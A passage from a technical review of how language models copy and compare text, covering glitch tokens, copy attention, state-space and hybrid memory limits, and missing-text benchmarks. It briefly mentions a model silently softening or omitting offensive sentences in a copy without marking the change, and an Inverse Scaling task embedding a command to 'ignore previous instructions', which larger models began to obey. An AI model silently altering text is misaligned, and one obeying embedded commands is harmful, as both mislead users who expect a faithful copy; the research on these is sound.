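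### Why unseen tokens become hard to tell apart

Lazić and colleagues found that unseen tokens end up with nearly identical output vectors, so the identity term doesn't help enough when a text contains several new symbols. A token's score is the dot product of its output vector with the model's final vector. Suppose two unseen tokens, U1 and U2, have output vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). If the final vector equals U1's output vector and U1 scores 10, then U2 scores 9. With 100 such tokens in the vocabulary, U1 gets less than 3% of the probability. It is still the most likely choice, but a small error elsewhere in the model could change that.

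Their contraction lemma gives a condition under which the vectors must move closer. For two tokens that are never the right answer in training, one step of gradient descent changes the distance between their output vectors so that

new distance ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) × old distance.

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, r is the maximum length of the final vector, and p is the highest probability the model gives either token on any training example. The distance shrinks whenever r²p is less than λ, which eventually happens because p falls towards zero as the model learns its training data.

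Each training step moves a token's output vector towards the contexts where it is the correct next token and away from those where it isn't. If a token is never correct, its vector only moves away from contexts, and two such vectors get almost the same updates. Weight decay then shrinks both vectors and the difference between them.

Weight decay may explain the smaller part of the effect in practice. Lazić and colleagues trained their puzzle-solving models for 50,000 steps with a learning rate of at most 0.0001 and a decay strength of 0.001. If the software multiplies the learning rate by the decay strength, as the lemma does, decay would close at most 0.5% of the distance. They also found that unseen tokens' vectors became alike even without weight decay. The shared pushes could cause this by giving all the vectors a large component in the same direction. The lemma covers plain gradient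 descent, but the experiments used AdamW, a more elaborate training method.

### What it takes to write an unseen name

The logic puzzles in these experiments consist of rules ("if A then B"), facts ("A") and a question ("B?"). Lazić and colleagues trained ten-layer models with 60 to 75 million parameters to write out the reasoning and then answer yes or no. The names in the training puzzles came from a set of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 single tokens, and 100 other tokens never appeared in those puzzles. Each test used 2,048 puzzles.

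All the models solved puzzles with familiar names. When the name in the question was unseen, the standard models failed because they had learned never to write such tokens. Models often replaced unseen names in rules with familiar ones, and often left them out of facts. In one case, a rule with "enchanting" and an unseen name became "If enchanting then perfect". Most wrong answers were "no" when the right answer was "yes".

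Copy attention is a small change that makes it easier for a model to write names that weren't in its training data. An ordinary head passes the vectors it attends to through learned matrices and later layers, which may distort an unfamiliar vector. A copy head takes the original input vectors of the tokens it attends to and adds their weighted average directly to the model's final vector. If it attends to one token, that token's score rises, whether or not the token appeared in training.

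| Treatment of token vectors | Standard model | Model with copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Fails on unseen names | Can write one unseen name if training used enough different names, but fails when all names are unseen |
| Frozen at their random starting values | Handles unseen names | Handles them better, or with less variety in training |
| Reset every 100 steps throughout training | Handles unseen names if training used enough different names | Handles unseen names with less variety |
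| Reset every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps only | Fails once the resets stop | Handles unseen names, except with the smallest training set of names |

The first row shows that copy attention overcomes the tendency never to write an unseen token, but can't distinguish tokens whose vectors are almost the same. Even with one unseen name, models trained on 600 or 2,400 names copied it early in training and later stopped, while the model trained on 9,600 names kept the ability. In the last row, the unseen vectors became similar again after the resets stopped, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but the copy heads attended sharply enough to distinguish them.

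Freezing the vectors isn't a practical remedy for a general-purpose model, because it made small models much worse at predicting web text. Copy attention made them slightly better. *Copy-Paste Language Models* tests a related design in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which gives an explicit probability to copying at each step. Its predictions improved most on the tokens it was likely to copy.

Google's Gemma 3 models show milder forms of the same effect. In the instruction-trained versions, Lazić and colleagues compared the 99 unused tokens with 100 ordinary ones. The table gives the average cosine similarity within each group.

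| Parameters | Unused tokens | Ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12 billion | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27 billion | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The unused tokens should be much easier to distinguish in a model with 27 billion parameters than in one with 1 billion. The smallest model needed about 5,000 steps of further training to solve 90% of logic puzzles that used these tokens as names, compared with fewer than 500 for adjectives or letters. The unused tokens' similar vectors may have caused the delay, but the model had also already learned the adjectives and letters.

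Real names are usually sequences of familiar tokens, which avoids the problem of similar output vectors but can create other problems. In a smaller experiment, Lazić and colleagues trained models on made-up names of up to two, three, four or five tokens and tested them on names one token longer. Accuracy fell in every case. Models trained on names of up to two or three tokens tended to cut longer names to that length. Those trained on up to four or five tokens had more trouble when two names began with the same tokens. These were small models trained only on puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about how well a large model would copy a long surname or file path.

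### Rare tokens in deployed models

Some tokens in deployed models' vocabularies hardly appeared in the training data, because developers often build the tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary that caused strange outputs in later models. To find such "glitch tokens", Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, ranked tokens by signs of undertraining, such as a vector that points in the same direction as those of known unused tokens. They then tested the most suspicious 2% with repetitive prompts that would lead a model to repeat any normal token. They counted a token as undertrained if the model gave it a probability below 1% every time.

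Typically, 0.1–1% of the tokens in a model's vocabulary failed. The match between the tokenizer and the training text mattered a lot. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, had 200 confirmed cases, compared with 67 in the largest GPT-2. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same data, had 10.

Current models still have the problem. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, to repeat every token in their vocabularies. The models failed on between 6.8% and 9.6% of the tokens. These figures don't show that the problem has grown since 2024, because Land and Bartolo tested only 2% of each vocabulary and left out fragments of characters, which Tang and colleagues included. Tokens that are rare in training data are usually rare in documents too, so the share of ordinary text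 affected should be far below 7%. When these tokens do appear, they are likely to be in product names, database fields and identifiers in code, where an exact copy matters most.

Tang and colleagues also found a partial remedy. For each glitch token, their software looks for a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same characters and substitutes it. For each of five models, they tested this on 2,000 tokens for which the model had failed at least one test of repeating, spelling or counting characters. The models' accuracy at copying the strings rose from 39.5% to 65.7%. The characters didn't change, so many of the original failures came from the token rather than the text. They cite user reports of similar behavior in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they tested only open models.

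### When a model corrects its source

A model can also miscopy text made entirely of familiar pieces. If the source contains "prios", a misspelling of "priors", the model may write "priors" because its training strongly favors the correct spelling. The source text and the training both affect the probability of the next token, and the more strongly a model has learned what text usually looks like, the more it may favor the correction.

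McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One winner, Resisting Correction, has 7,344 examples. Each prompt contains an instruction to repeat the input, some examples of exact repetition, and a sentence with a typo, a grammatical error or a changed word in a famous quotation. The score depends on whether the model gives a higher probability to the word in the input or to the expected one.

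Small models usually chose the word in the source, and larger models chose the correction more often. Some series began to improve again at their largest sizes, but DeepMind's Chinchilla was the only series whose largest model did better than its smallest. Training to follow instructions made the trend worse in one OpenAI series and one Anthropic series. An early version of GPT-4 also corrected a misspelling that it should have repeated.

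Another winner, Memo Trap, tests whether a model can avoid reciting a phrase it has memorized. In one prompt, the model must finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of the usual "fonder". Most model series got steadily worse with size, and GPT-4 did worse than random guessing. Because the model has to write a new ending, the task measures the influence of memorized text more than the ability to copy.

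The meaning of a text can also interfere with copying if the text is an instruction. In one of the contest's tasks, models had to repeat or capitalize sentences and ignore any commands in them. One sentence was a command to ignore previous instructions and list the Seven Dwarfs. Models first got better at this task as their training compute increased, then got worse as they began to follow the commands.

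All of these models are now years old, and the two-word tests measure preferences between given options, not how often a model would make the correction when writing a whole copy. More broadly, McCoy and colleagues found in 2024 that language models' performance depends on how common the task, the input and the output are in their training data, even when this makes no difference to the method required (summarized in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, 2025). For example, a Caesar cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, whether the text is English or nonsense, and copying is the same task with a shift of zero.

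Newer models are much better at a related task. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models can follow instructions that go against what they usually learn in training, including requests for text with deliberate flaws. In English, OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on these requests, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus scored 84%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78%, all with reasoning turned on. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 45%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 57%, and the version without reasoning scored 36%.

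Reasoning therefore seems to help models override their habits, though there were only 43 English questions of this kind. The task is also easier than faithful copying in one respect, because the model is prompted to find the flaws. A model copying a long document isn't warned that an odd word is intentional.

Memorization still misleads recent models when a text differs from a familiar version. *The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026) tested nine models on well-known riddles and on altered versions with different answers. The better a model could recite the original riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. The odds of solving an altered riddle fell by about 24% for each standard deviation increase in memorization. This is a correlation, and the models had to answer the riddles rather than copy them, but a model that overlooks a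 change when answering might also overlook it when copying.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. The researchers further trained models with a secret four-digit code visible in the text. When they replaced the code, the models always output the new one. But when they hid the code, the models showed no sign of having memorized the old one, so the new code had no competition from memory, unlike an altered line in a famous poem.

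Models can also miscopy text whose wording is predictable. In *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), three commercial models reproduced contract text exactly in only 33–56% of cases.

### Inability and refusal

A failed copy doesn't always mean that the model couldn't make a correct one. Resisting Correction shows that smaller models could choose the misspelled word where larger models in the same series failed. The larger models probably could too, but gave more weight to the usual spelling. Glitch tokens are closer to a true inability, because the model can't reliably write them even when the instruction is clear.

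Claude Opus 4 refused to copy some of Chroma's texts over copyright, but it may still have been able to copy them. A test that counts refusals as wrong copies therefore doesn't measure only the ability to copy.

Changing one part of the prompt at a time can help separate these causes. If a model copies a passage correctly after the user explains that they wrote it, the earlier failure was probably a refusal. If it copies correctly once the prompt says that the misspellings are deliberate, the model was probably correcting them before. If neither change helps but splitting the text into different tokens does, the original tokens probably caused the failure.

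An explicit refusal is easy to notice, but a model might instead soften or omit an offensive sentence without marking the change, and the result would look like an ordinary copying error. If the changes fell mainly on the offensive parts, that could be a clue that they weren't random.

### Do models represent symbols apart from their content?

Trained models seem to have some machinery that handles symbols by their role in a pattern. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied it in Llama 3 70B in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and an incomplete third. For the pattern ABA, the examples might be "lamp river lamp" and "seven cloud seven", followed by "pen grass". The next word should then be "pen". If the examples followed the pattern ABB instead, it would be "grass". The tokens were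 random English ones, so the model could not get the answer from a familiar phrase. It was right 95% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing between the two words at random.

Yang and colleagues identified three steps, each carried out by a different group of attention heads.

1. In early layers, some heads compare the tokens in each example and mark the last one by its role, A or B.
2. In middle layers, other heads use the roles in the earlier examples to predict which role comes next.
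3. In late layers, a third group finds the token with that role in the unfinished example and raises its score.

To test this account, the researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts in which the same token had different roles, and moved the output of individual heads from one run into the other. For heads in the first two groups, this pushed the model's answer towards the other role, as predicted. Switching off the most important heads of any group quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. When the researchers switched off the least important heads in the same layers instead, they had to switch off nearly all the model's heads to get the same effect.

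The heads in the second group are mostly not ordinary induction heads. The scores that identify the two kinds correlated at only 0.13. This suggests that the model can choose what to copy without matching earlier tokens, at least for short patterns.

However, this separation from content is incomplete, because the outputs of the first two groups mostly reflected each token's role but also contained some information about which token it was. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models reason better about some subjects than others. The third step also has to produce the actual token, so a model could choose the right place to copy from and still fail on a glitch token. Because the prompts used random tokens, the experiment doesn't test whether these heads would still determine the output if the pattern and a well-known phrase called for different words.

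## Do state-space and hybrid models copy as well as transformers?

State-space models copy long texts less accurately than transformers. Their memory has a fixed size, which limits how much they can copy, but most of their observed failures happen well below that limit. Hybrid models, which use attention in only some of their layers, come close to transformers on retrieval tests.

The main reason to replace attention is to save memory. A transformer stores a key and a value for every token it has read, in every attention layer. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that one ordinary attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter design needs 512 MiB for about 32,000 tokens. The recurrent layer in their hybrid, which reads the tokens in order and updates a state, needs 1.05 MiB for a text of any length.

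### How a fixed-size state works

Linear attention, a close relative of the state-space model, has the simplest update. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, write it as

S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

o_t = S_tᵀ q_t

where k, v and q are the key, value and query of ordinary attention and S is a grid of numbers. Each new token adds its key–value pair to the grid. The output is the sum of all the stored values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the current query.

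A linear attention layer returns exactly the right value if the query equals one stored key and all the other keys are at right angles to it. But a 64-dimensional space has room for only 64 directions at right angles to each other. With more tokens than that, some keys must overlap, and the output contains a little of the wrong values. Softmax attention can suppress the wrong tokens by magnifying the differences between scores, but linear attention can't because it has already added all the values together.

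Many designs therefore erase old information to make room. Mamba, the best-known state-space model, uses the update

h_t = Ā_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + x_t B̄_t

as Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*. Here h is the state, x_t is the input, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The model computes Ā_t and B̄_t from the current token, so it can choose what to keep. If it kept 99% of an entry at every step, only 0.004% would be left after 1,000 tokens. DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, instead removes what the state holds under the current key before it writes the new value.

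### How many texts a state can distinguish

*Repeat After Me* proves a limit that applies to every model with a fixed-size state. A state of b bits has at most 2ᵇ possible values. After the model has read the source and the cue to copy, everything it writes depends on that state, so it can produce at most 2ᵇ different copies. With a vocabulary of D tokens, there are Dᴸ possible sources of length L. If all of them are equally likely,

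chance of an exact copy ≤ 2ᵇ / Dᴸ.

For example, a random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.61 bits, so 1,000 such tokens carry about 15,610 bits. If the state is ten bits too small, the model can copy at most one in 1,024 possible sources, and if it is twenty bits too small, at most one in a million. Adding parameters without enlarging the state doesn't help, because the weights are the same for every source.

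Retrieving a single token can require just as much memory if the question comes after the text. In *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024) study a task in which the model reads N symbols and then a number p, and must return the symbol at position p. A recurrent model must store all the symbols before it reads p, so it needs a state of at least N bits. A one-layer transformer can look back at the symbols, and its width needs to grow only with log N. The paper proves a similar gap for comparing two strings.

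These bounds show how much state is necessary, but a model may need more. Koren and colleagues study associative recall, where a model reads pairs of keys and values and must return the value for a given key. In a simplified Mamba layer, the state needed to answer correctly with high probability grows in proportion to the number of pairs, because the wrong values that leak into the output mostly cancel out. In the worst case they add up, and the construction that guarantees the right answer in every context needs a state that grows with the square of the number of pairs.

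### The comparison with Mamba in 2024

*Repeat After Me* compared transformers and Mamba models, each with about 160 million parameters, that were trained to copy random letters. On strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers to learn the task. When the models were trained only on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's exact-match accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings got longer. The transformers' accuracy fell more gradually, and with Hard-ALiBi it stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

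The same paper also compared pretrained Mamba models with Pythia transformers of similar size, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both families used the same training text and tokenizer, and Mamba was generally slightly better at predicting text. The prompt contained a web passage twice, followed by its first word, and the model had to write the passage a third time. On long passages, the smallest Pythia did far better than the largest Mamba. When the words were shuffled, the largest Mamba made no exact copies at a length of 300.

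In a more practical test, the models had to find a person's number in a phone book. The smallest Pythia beat the largest Mamba when the book had 70 or more entries.

Later versions of Mamba have the same trouble with length. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) describes Mamba2 models trained to copy 50 to 100 tokens. They had little success at 150 tokens and none at 200.

### Does the bound explain these failures?

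The size of the state can't explain why Mamba failed just beyond 50 letters. A random letter carries 4.7 bits, so a string of 100 letters carries 470 bits. A state of only 1,000 32-bit numbers has 32,000 bits. *Repeat After Me* also notes that the large pretrained Mamba models had enough bits to store the web passages they failed to copy.

Ordinary prose needs even less space, because much of it is predictable. A small transformer that Lindqvist and Orvieto trained predicts web text with an average loss of about 3.4 bits per token, whereas a random token from its vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15 bits. Ideal compression based on those predictions would fit 1,000 tokens of web text into about 3,400 bits.

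Current states are also much larger. The state of one recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid holds about 553,000 16-bit numbers, or 8.8 million bits. The counting bound alone would allow it to store more than 560,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

Trained layers use only a small part of that capacity. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single linear-attention layers of many sizes to copy random tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096. The layers got about one token right for every 30 numbers in the state. If those are 16-bit numbers, they can hold 480 bits, and each token carries 12, so the layers stored about a fortieth of what the bound allows. On associative recall, state size mattered much more than the number of parameters, and accuracy fell gradually as the number of pairs grew. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) likewise finds that larger states handle more pairs,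 while full attention is right at least 99.9% of the time in every setting tested.

With a larger state and a vocabulary of 32,000, the best single layer correctly predicted 3,743 of 4,096 random tokens, or about one for every 35 numbers in its state. If the recurrent layers of Olmo Hybrid matched that rate, each could retain roughly 15,000 random tokens. This limit would matter for long lists of identifiers, keys or measurements, but much less for a few pages of prose.

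These counts overstate how well the layers would copy on their own. The researchers used teacher forcing, giving the model the correct earlier tokens of the copy at each step, even if it had just made a mistake. They also stopped the state from changing during the copy. Even so, the best layer got more than 350 of the 4,096 tokens wrong.

### Training a model to use its memory

Lindqvist and Orvieto then compared a DeltaNet language model with a transformer, each with about 340 million parameters and the same training text. On passages of 2,048 tokens, the transformer predicted 95.4% of the copied tokens correctly and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet was right about 50% of the time, roughly what it scored without having seen the passage at all. (Teacher forcing lets a model guess many tokens from the wording so far.)

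Training both models on copying removed most of this gap without enlarging DeltaNet's state. DeltaNet's accuracy at 4,096 tokens rose to 99.8%, while the transformer made no mistakes at that length. DeltaNet still got about eight tokens wrong per copy on average, so few of its copies are likely to be exact unless the errors cluster in a few copies. The training also reduced DeltaNet's accuracy at predicting ordinary text from 49.4% to 22.4%.

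Ordinary training text does little to teach a model this skill. In one sample, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same context. The researchers therefore repeated some sentences later in the same context and gave more weight in training to tokens that were easier to predict with a longer context. Using both methods for the last 20% of training raised accuracy at extracting facts from documents by an average of 18.5 percentage points across four recurrent designs, and made the models only slightly worse at predicting text.

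Accuracy improved less reliably on complete answers than on single tokens. One model trained with both methods from the start reached 98.1% teacher-forced accuracy on needle tests, but it wrote only 65.8% of complete answers correctly on a slightly wider set of tests.

### When looking back at every token isn't enough

In the copying experiment, the transformer's accuracy fell from 100% at 4,096 tokens to 3% at 8,192, beyond its training length, while DeltaNet still predicted 62% of tokens correctly at 16,384. The transformer had stored every token of the source but could no longer retrieve the right one.

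Repetition can cause the same problem within the training length. *Repeat After Me* also tested copying on random strings in which part of the string was replaced with a phrase from elsewhere in it. A transformer with Hard-ALiBi copied these strings about equally well for repeated phrases of up to four tokens, but less accurately for phrases of five or more. Its accuracy matched that of a simple program that finds its place by looking up the last five tokens.

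Repetitive text takes very little memory. A run of 3,000 identical letters can be stored as one letter and a 12-bit count, so the bound hardly limits a state-space model here. In principle, its state could count the letters, but the model would have to learn to do so, and recurrent layers don't guarantee that it will. Qwen3.5, which Merrill and colleagues list as a hybrid, was one of the models that failed on long runs in Guo and colleagues' tests.

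### How many attention layers does a hybrid need?

A hybrid model consists mostly of recurrent layers, with attention layers at intervals. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) cites released examples including Nemotron-H, Jamba and IBM's Granite 4.0. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that one Mamba layer followed by two attention layers can be enough for a recall task, but practical models use more layers.

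In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with different recurrent designs and proportions of attention. They measured recall in the 1.3-billion-parameter models with RULER, whose tests include finding facts in long texts. Models without attention scored about 0.1 to 0.35, compared with about 0.42 for a transformer. With one attention layer for every three recurrent ones, most designs approached or exceeded the transformer's score. The proportion of attention made almost no difference to the models' average score on general language tests, so those tests wouldn't show whether a model has too little attention for recall.

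The recurrent design mattered as well. RetNet, which forgets at a fixed rate regardless of the text, had almost no recall even with attention layers added. These models read at most 4,096 tokens, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether the same proportions work for larger models and longer texts.

Olmo Hybrid, which has 7 billion parameters, uses the same three-to-one ratio. The table compares its RULER scores with those of Olmo 3, a similar transformer. YaRN and DroPE are ways of adapting a model's positional encoding to longer texts.

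| Model | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

Olmo Hybrid was slightly worse than Olmo 3 on the shortest texts and better on all the longer ones. But three quarters of Olmo 3's layers see only a window of recent tokens, and Olmo Hybrid replaces exactly those layers with recurrent ones. The result shows that recurrent layers can be a good substitute for windowed attention, which also has a limited memory.

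RULER doesn't measure exact copying of whole passages, and exact-match scores for hybrids are scarce. The closest evidence comes from tests by Guo and colleagues, in which Qwen3.5 copied random letters almost perfectly. A pure state-space model with similar training might do worse, but nobody has compared the two at this scale.

### Which layers do the retrieving?

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off attention heads in three hybrids (two versions of RecurrentGemma and one of Jamba). Without any attention, all three scored zero on needle tests. The paper reports that about 15% of the heads were enough for near-perfect retrieval. That figure is uncertain, because the paper also reports that Jamba's accuracy declined once fewer than 27 of the 32 heads per layer remained.

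Michalak and Abreu conclude that only attention retrieves. However, switching off all attention also disrupts the input to the recurrent layers, which could make them look less capable than they are. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) avoided this problem by swapping in signals that the same model had produced on a similar prompt. Its questions took two steps to answer. For example, if the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model must identify Alice before it can say where the ball is.

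In the hybrids studied, recurrent layers carried the intermediate answer ("Alice") forward, and attention heads used it to look up the place. In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of this lookup on one task, though only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* also finds that linear attention helps determine what softmax attention retrieves.

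Recurrent layers could sometimes retrieve a fact themselves. When Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, the odds of giving the new answer rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 in four of seven hybrids. The effect was modest, and exact copying in current hybrids probably still depends on a few attention layers. Later training can damage these layers. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on written-out reasoning can break a hybrid's long-range recall.

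### Reading twice and using tools

A recurrent model needs much less memory when the question comes before the text. In one task in *Repeat After Me*, models had to find a given phrase in a string and return what followed it. Fixed-state models did poorly on long strings when the phrase came last, but handled them perfectly when it came first, because they could ignore everything that didn't match.

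A method called Just Read Twice uses this idea by repeating the text and the question in the prompt, so the model has already processed the question when it reads the text again. The method didn't restore retrieval in Michalak and Abreu's hybrids once attention was switched off.

Reading the source a second time doesn't raise the bound on copying a whole text. However many times the model reads the source, it starts writing with a state of b bits, so it can produce at most 2ᵇ different copies. The pretrained Mamba models that failed to copy web passages had read each passage twice.

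Tools can remove the limit if the model can use them repeatedly. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proves that fixed-state models eventually fail as a task's outputs get longer and more varied. This holds even if they can reason in writing first or make a single tool call, because the reasoning and the tool's result both have to pass through the same state. A model that can make as many calls as it needs can keep information outside its state and read it back in pieces. The paper also proves that, with suitable training examples, such a model can learn any computationally tractable task of this kind at every length.

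In one set of experiments, a Mamba model with an external memory was trained to add numbers of up to five digits and could then add 1,000-digit numbers. On a coding task, Mamba did better than a Pythia transformer on projects larger than those in training when it could run the code and edit files step by step. Pythia did better with a single round of tool use. The training examples showed the models how to use the tools for each task, so a model trained without such examples might not do as well.

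Copying could work the same way. A model could request 100 tokens, write them out and request the next 100. It would need to hold only about 1,561 bits of random text at a time, plus 20 bits to keep its place in a source of a million tokens. But if the model copied each token with 99.8% accuracy and its errors were independent, about 18% of the 100-token pieces would contain a mistake.

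## Can transformers tell whether two texts are identical?

A transformer with two layers can in principle decide whether any two texts of a given length are identical. Trained models are much less reliable, especially when one text lacks something that the other contains. One reason is that a single difference is hard to detect among thousands of matches.

### How much information a comparison needs

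The earlier argument about Alice and Bob also applies to comparison. Suppose each has a string of n bits, and they must always determine correctly whether the strings are the same. If Alice's message to Bob has fewer than n bits, she must send the same message for two different strings, u and v. When Bob holds u, he can't tell whether Alice has u or v, so he gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one. Even if they send messages back and forth, they still need about n bits in total.

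Bhattamishra and colleagues use this argument to prove limits on models. After a recurrent model reads the first string, it can carry only its state forward to the second. The state therefore acts as Alice's message and needs about n bits.

In a one-layer transformer, attention divides a weighted sum of values by the sum of the weights. Alice can compute both sums for her tokens and Bob for his, and they can then add the results. They exchange at most 3m(p + log N)H bits, where m is the model's width, H the number of heads, p the bits per number and N the total number of tokens. To compare strings of n bits, the model therefore needs

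mH ≥ roughly n / (3(p + log N)).

With 16-bit numbers and two strings of 10,000 bits, the required size is only about 110, so the bound doesn't rule out even a single head of width 128. The bound matters more for very long texts, because the required size grows almost in proportion to the length.

These limits apply only to models that must be right on every pair. If Alice and Bob accept a tiny risk of error, a short fingerprint is enough. Before seeing their strings, they choose 20 random sets of positions by tossing a coin for each position in each set. Alice then sends Bob one bit for each set to indicate whether her string has an odd or even number of ones at those positions. Identical strings always match on all 20 bits, while different strings do so with a probability of about one in a million.

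To copy a text, a recurrent model has to hold all of it in its state, but it could compare two texts using something like a short fingerprint of each. If training found such a method, a model with a small state could be very good at comparing texts that it could never copy.

### Why two layers are enough

Bhattamishra and colleagues also construct a two-layer transformer that solves the equality task and whose width grows only with the logarithm of the length.

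1. In the first layer, each token of the second string attends to its partner, the token at the same place in the first string. A feed-forward network outputs 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match.
2. In the second layer, the model averages these flags. The strings are identical only if the average is zero.

This construction is for strings of a known, equal length, so the partner is always the same distance back. In real documents, an added word moves everything after it. A check at that fixed distance would then find differences almost everywhere, which shows that the texts differ but not where the word was added. To find the added word, the model has to align the texts, which is much like keeping its place while copying.

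### One mismatch in 10,000

Suppose two strings of 10,000 tokens differ in one place. The flag for that place is 1 and the other 9,999 are 0, so their average is 0.0001, and the model has to distinguish this from 0.

In exact arithmetic, the transformer could multiply the average by 10,000, but this would also magnify any errors in the flags. Suppose a trained model's flag for a match varies between 0 and 0.001 depending on the token. The average for two identical texts could then be anywhere in that range, and one real mismatch would change it too little to be detected.

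Rounding can also remove the difference, depending on how the model records it. If the model used 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, the average would be 0.9999, which both common 16-bit formats round to 1. Swapping the two values would make the average 0.0001, which both formats can distinguish from 0.

Sharply focused attention avoids the averaging problem. If a mismatch has an attention score s higher than a match, a single mismatch among n comparisons gets a share of

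eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1)

of the attention. When there is no mismatch, attention spreads over flags that are all 0, and the output is still 0.

| Comparisons | Share of the mismatch if s = 0 | Share if s = 10 | s needed for a 99% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 99.6% | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 68.8% | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 2.2% | 18.4 |

The required gap grows with the logarithm of the length, by about 4.6 for every hundredfold increase. As in copying, fixed weights limit this gap, so a model that detects one mismatch among 100 tokens could miss it among a million. The first layer has a similar requirement because it must focus on one partner among all the tokens.

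In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2020) proved a general form of this limit. In a softmax transformer with fixed weights, changing any one token except the last changes the final output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the input length. Hahn applied the result to parity, where changing any single bit changes the right answer. Comparing two identical texts is just as sensitive, because changing any one token makes them different.

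A transformer can still answer correctly when the signal shrinks. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a transformer that decides parity correctly at every length, though with less confidence as the text grows. Layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size, can restore the confidence by magnifying small differences. They also proposed multiplying attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length, which makes the gap grow at the required rate shown in the table.

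### When one bit of precision matters

A transformer's ability to compare strings can depend on a single bit of numerical precision. In *Every Bit Counts*, Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) study one-layer transformers that use fixed-point numbers, which are evenly spaced. For every p, they describe an equality task on strings of 2p − 1 bits that such a transformer can solve with p-bit numbers but not with (p − 1)-bit numbers. For example, the task on 15-bit strings requires 8-bit numbers.

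The construction checks the first half of the strings with the weighted sum of values in the attention formula, and the second half with the sum of the weights. A rough count is consistent with the threshold, since two numbers of p − 1 bits hold 2p − 2 bits in total, one fewer than the string contains.

The theorem assumes a particular way of turning the strings into vectors, and its construction is tiny, with three-dimensional queries and values that are single numbers. We can therefore infer little about a large model from its exact threshold. Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that the theorem helps explain why models lose accuracy when engineers store their numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. They cite a drop from 84.06% to 79.61% for BERT, an older language model, on a collection of language tests called GLUE. This is weaker evidence than their own experiments, because GLUE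 mostly tests meaning rather than exact equality and BERT has many layers. In their experiments, one-layer transformers learned to test equality and became less accurate as precision fell.

### Finding missing text

In practice, people usually want to know where two texts differ. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. Their benchmark, *AbsenceBench*, has 4,302 pairs drawn from poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, sequences of numbers, and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to code). The two versions together average only about 5,000 tokens.

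The score, called F1, is

F1 = 2T / (2T + F + M),

where T is the number of missing lines the model listed, F the number of lines it listed that were not missing, and M the number of missing lines it left out. A model therefore can't get a high score by listing the whole original. The table shows results for four of the 14 models, with F1 in percent. In the rows labelled "gaps marked", the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed something.

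| Model | Average | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6 | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
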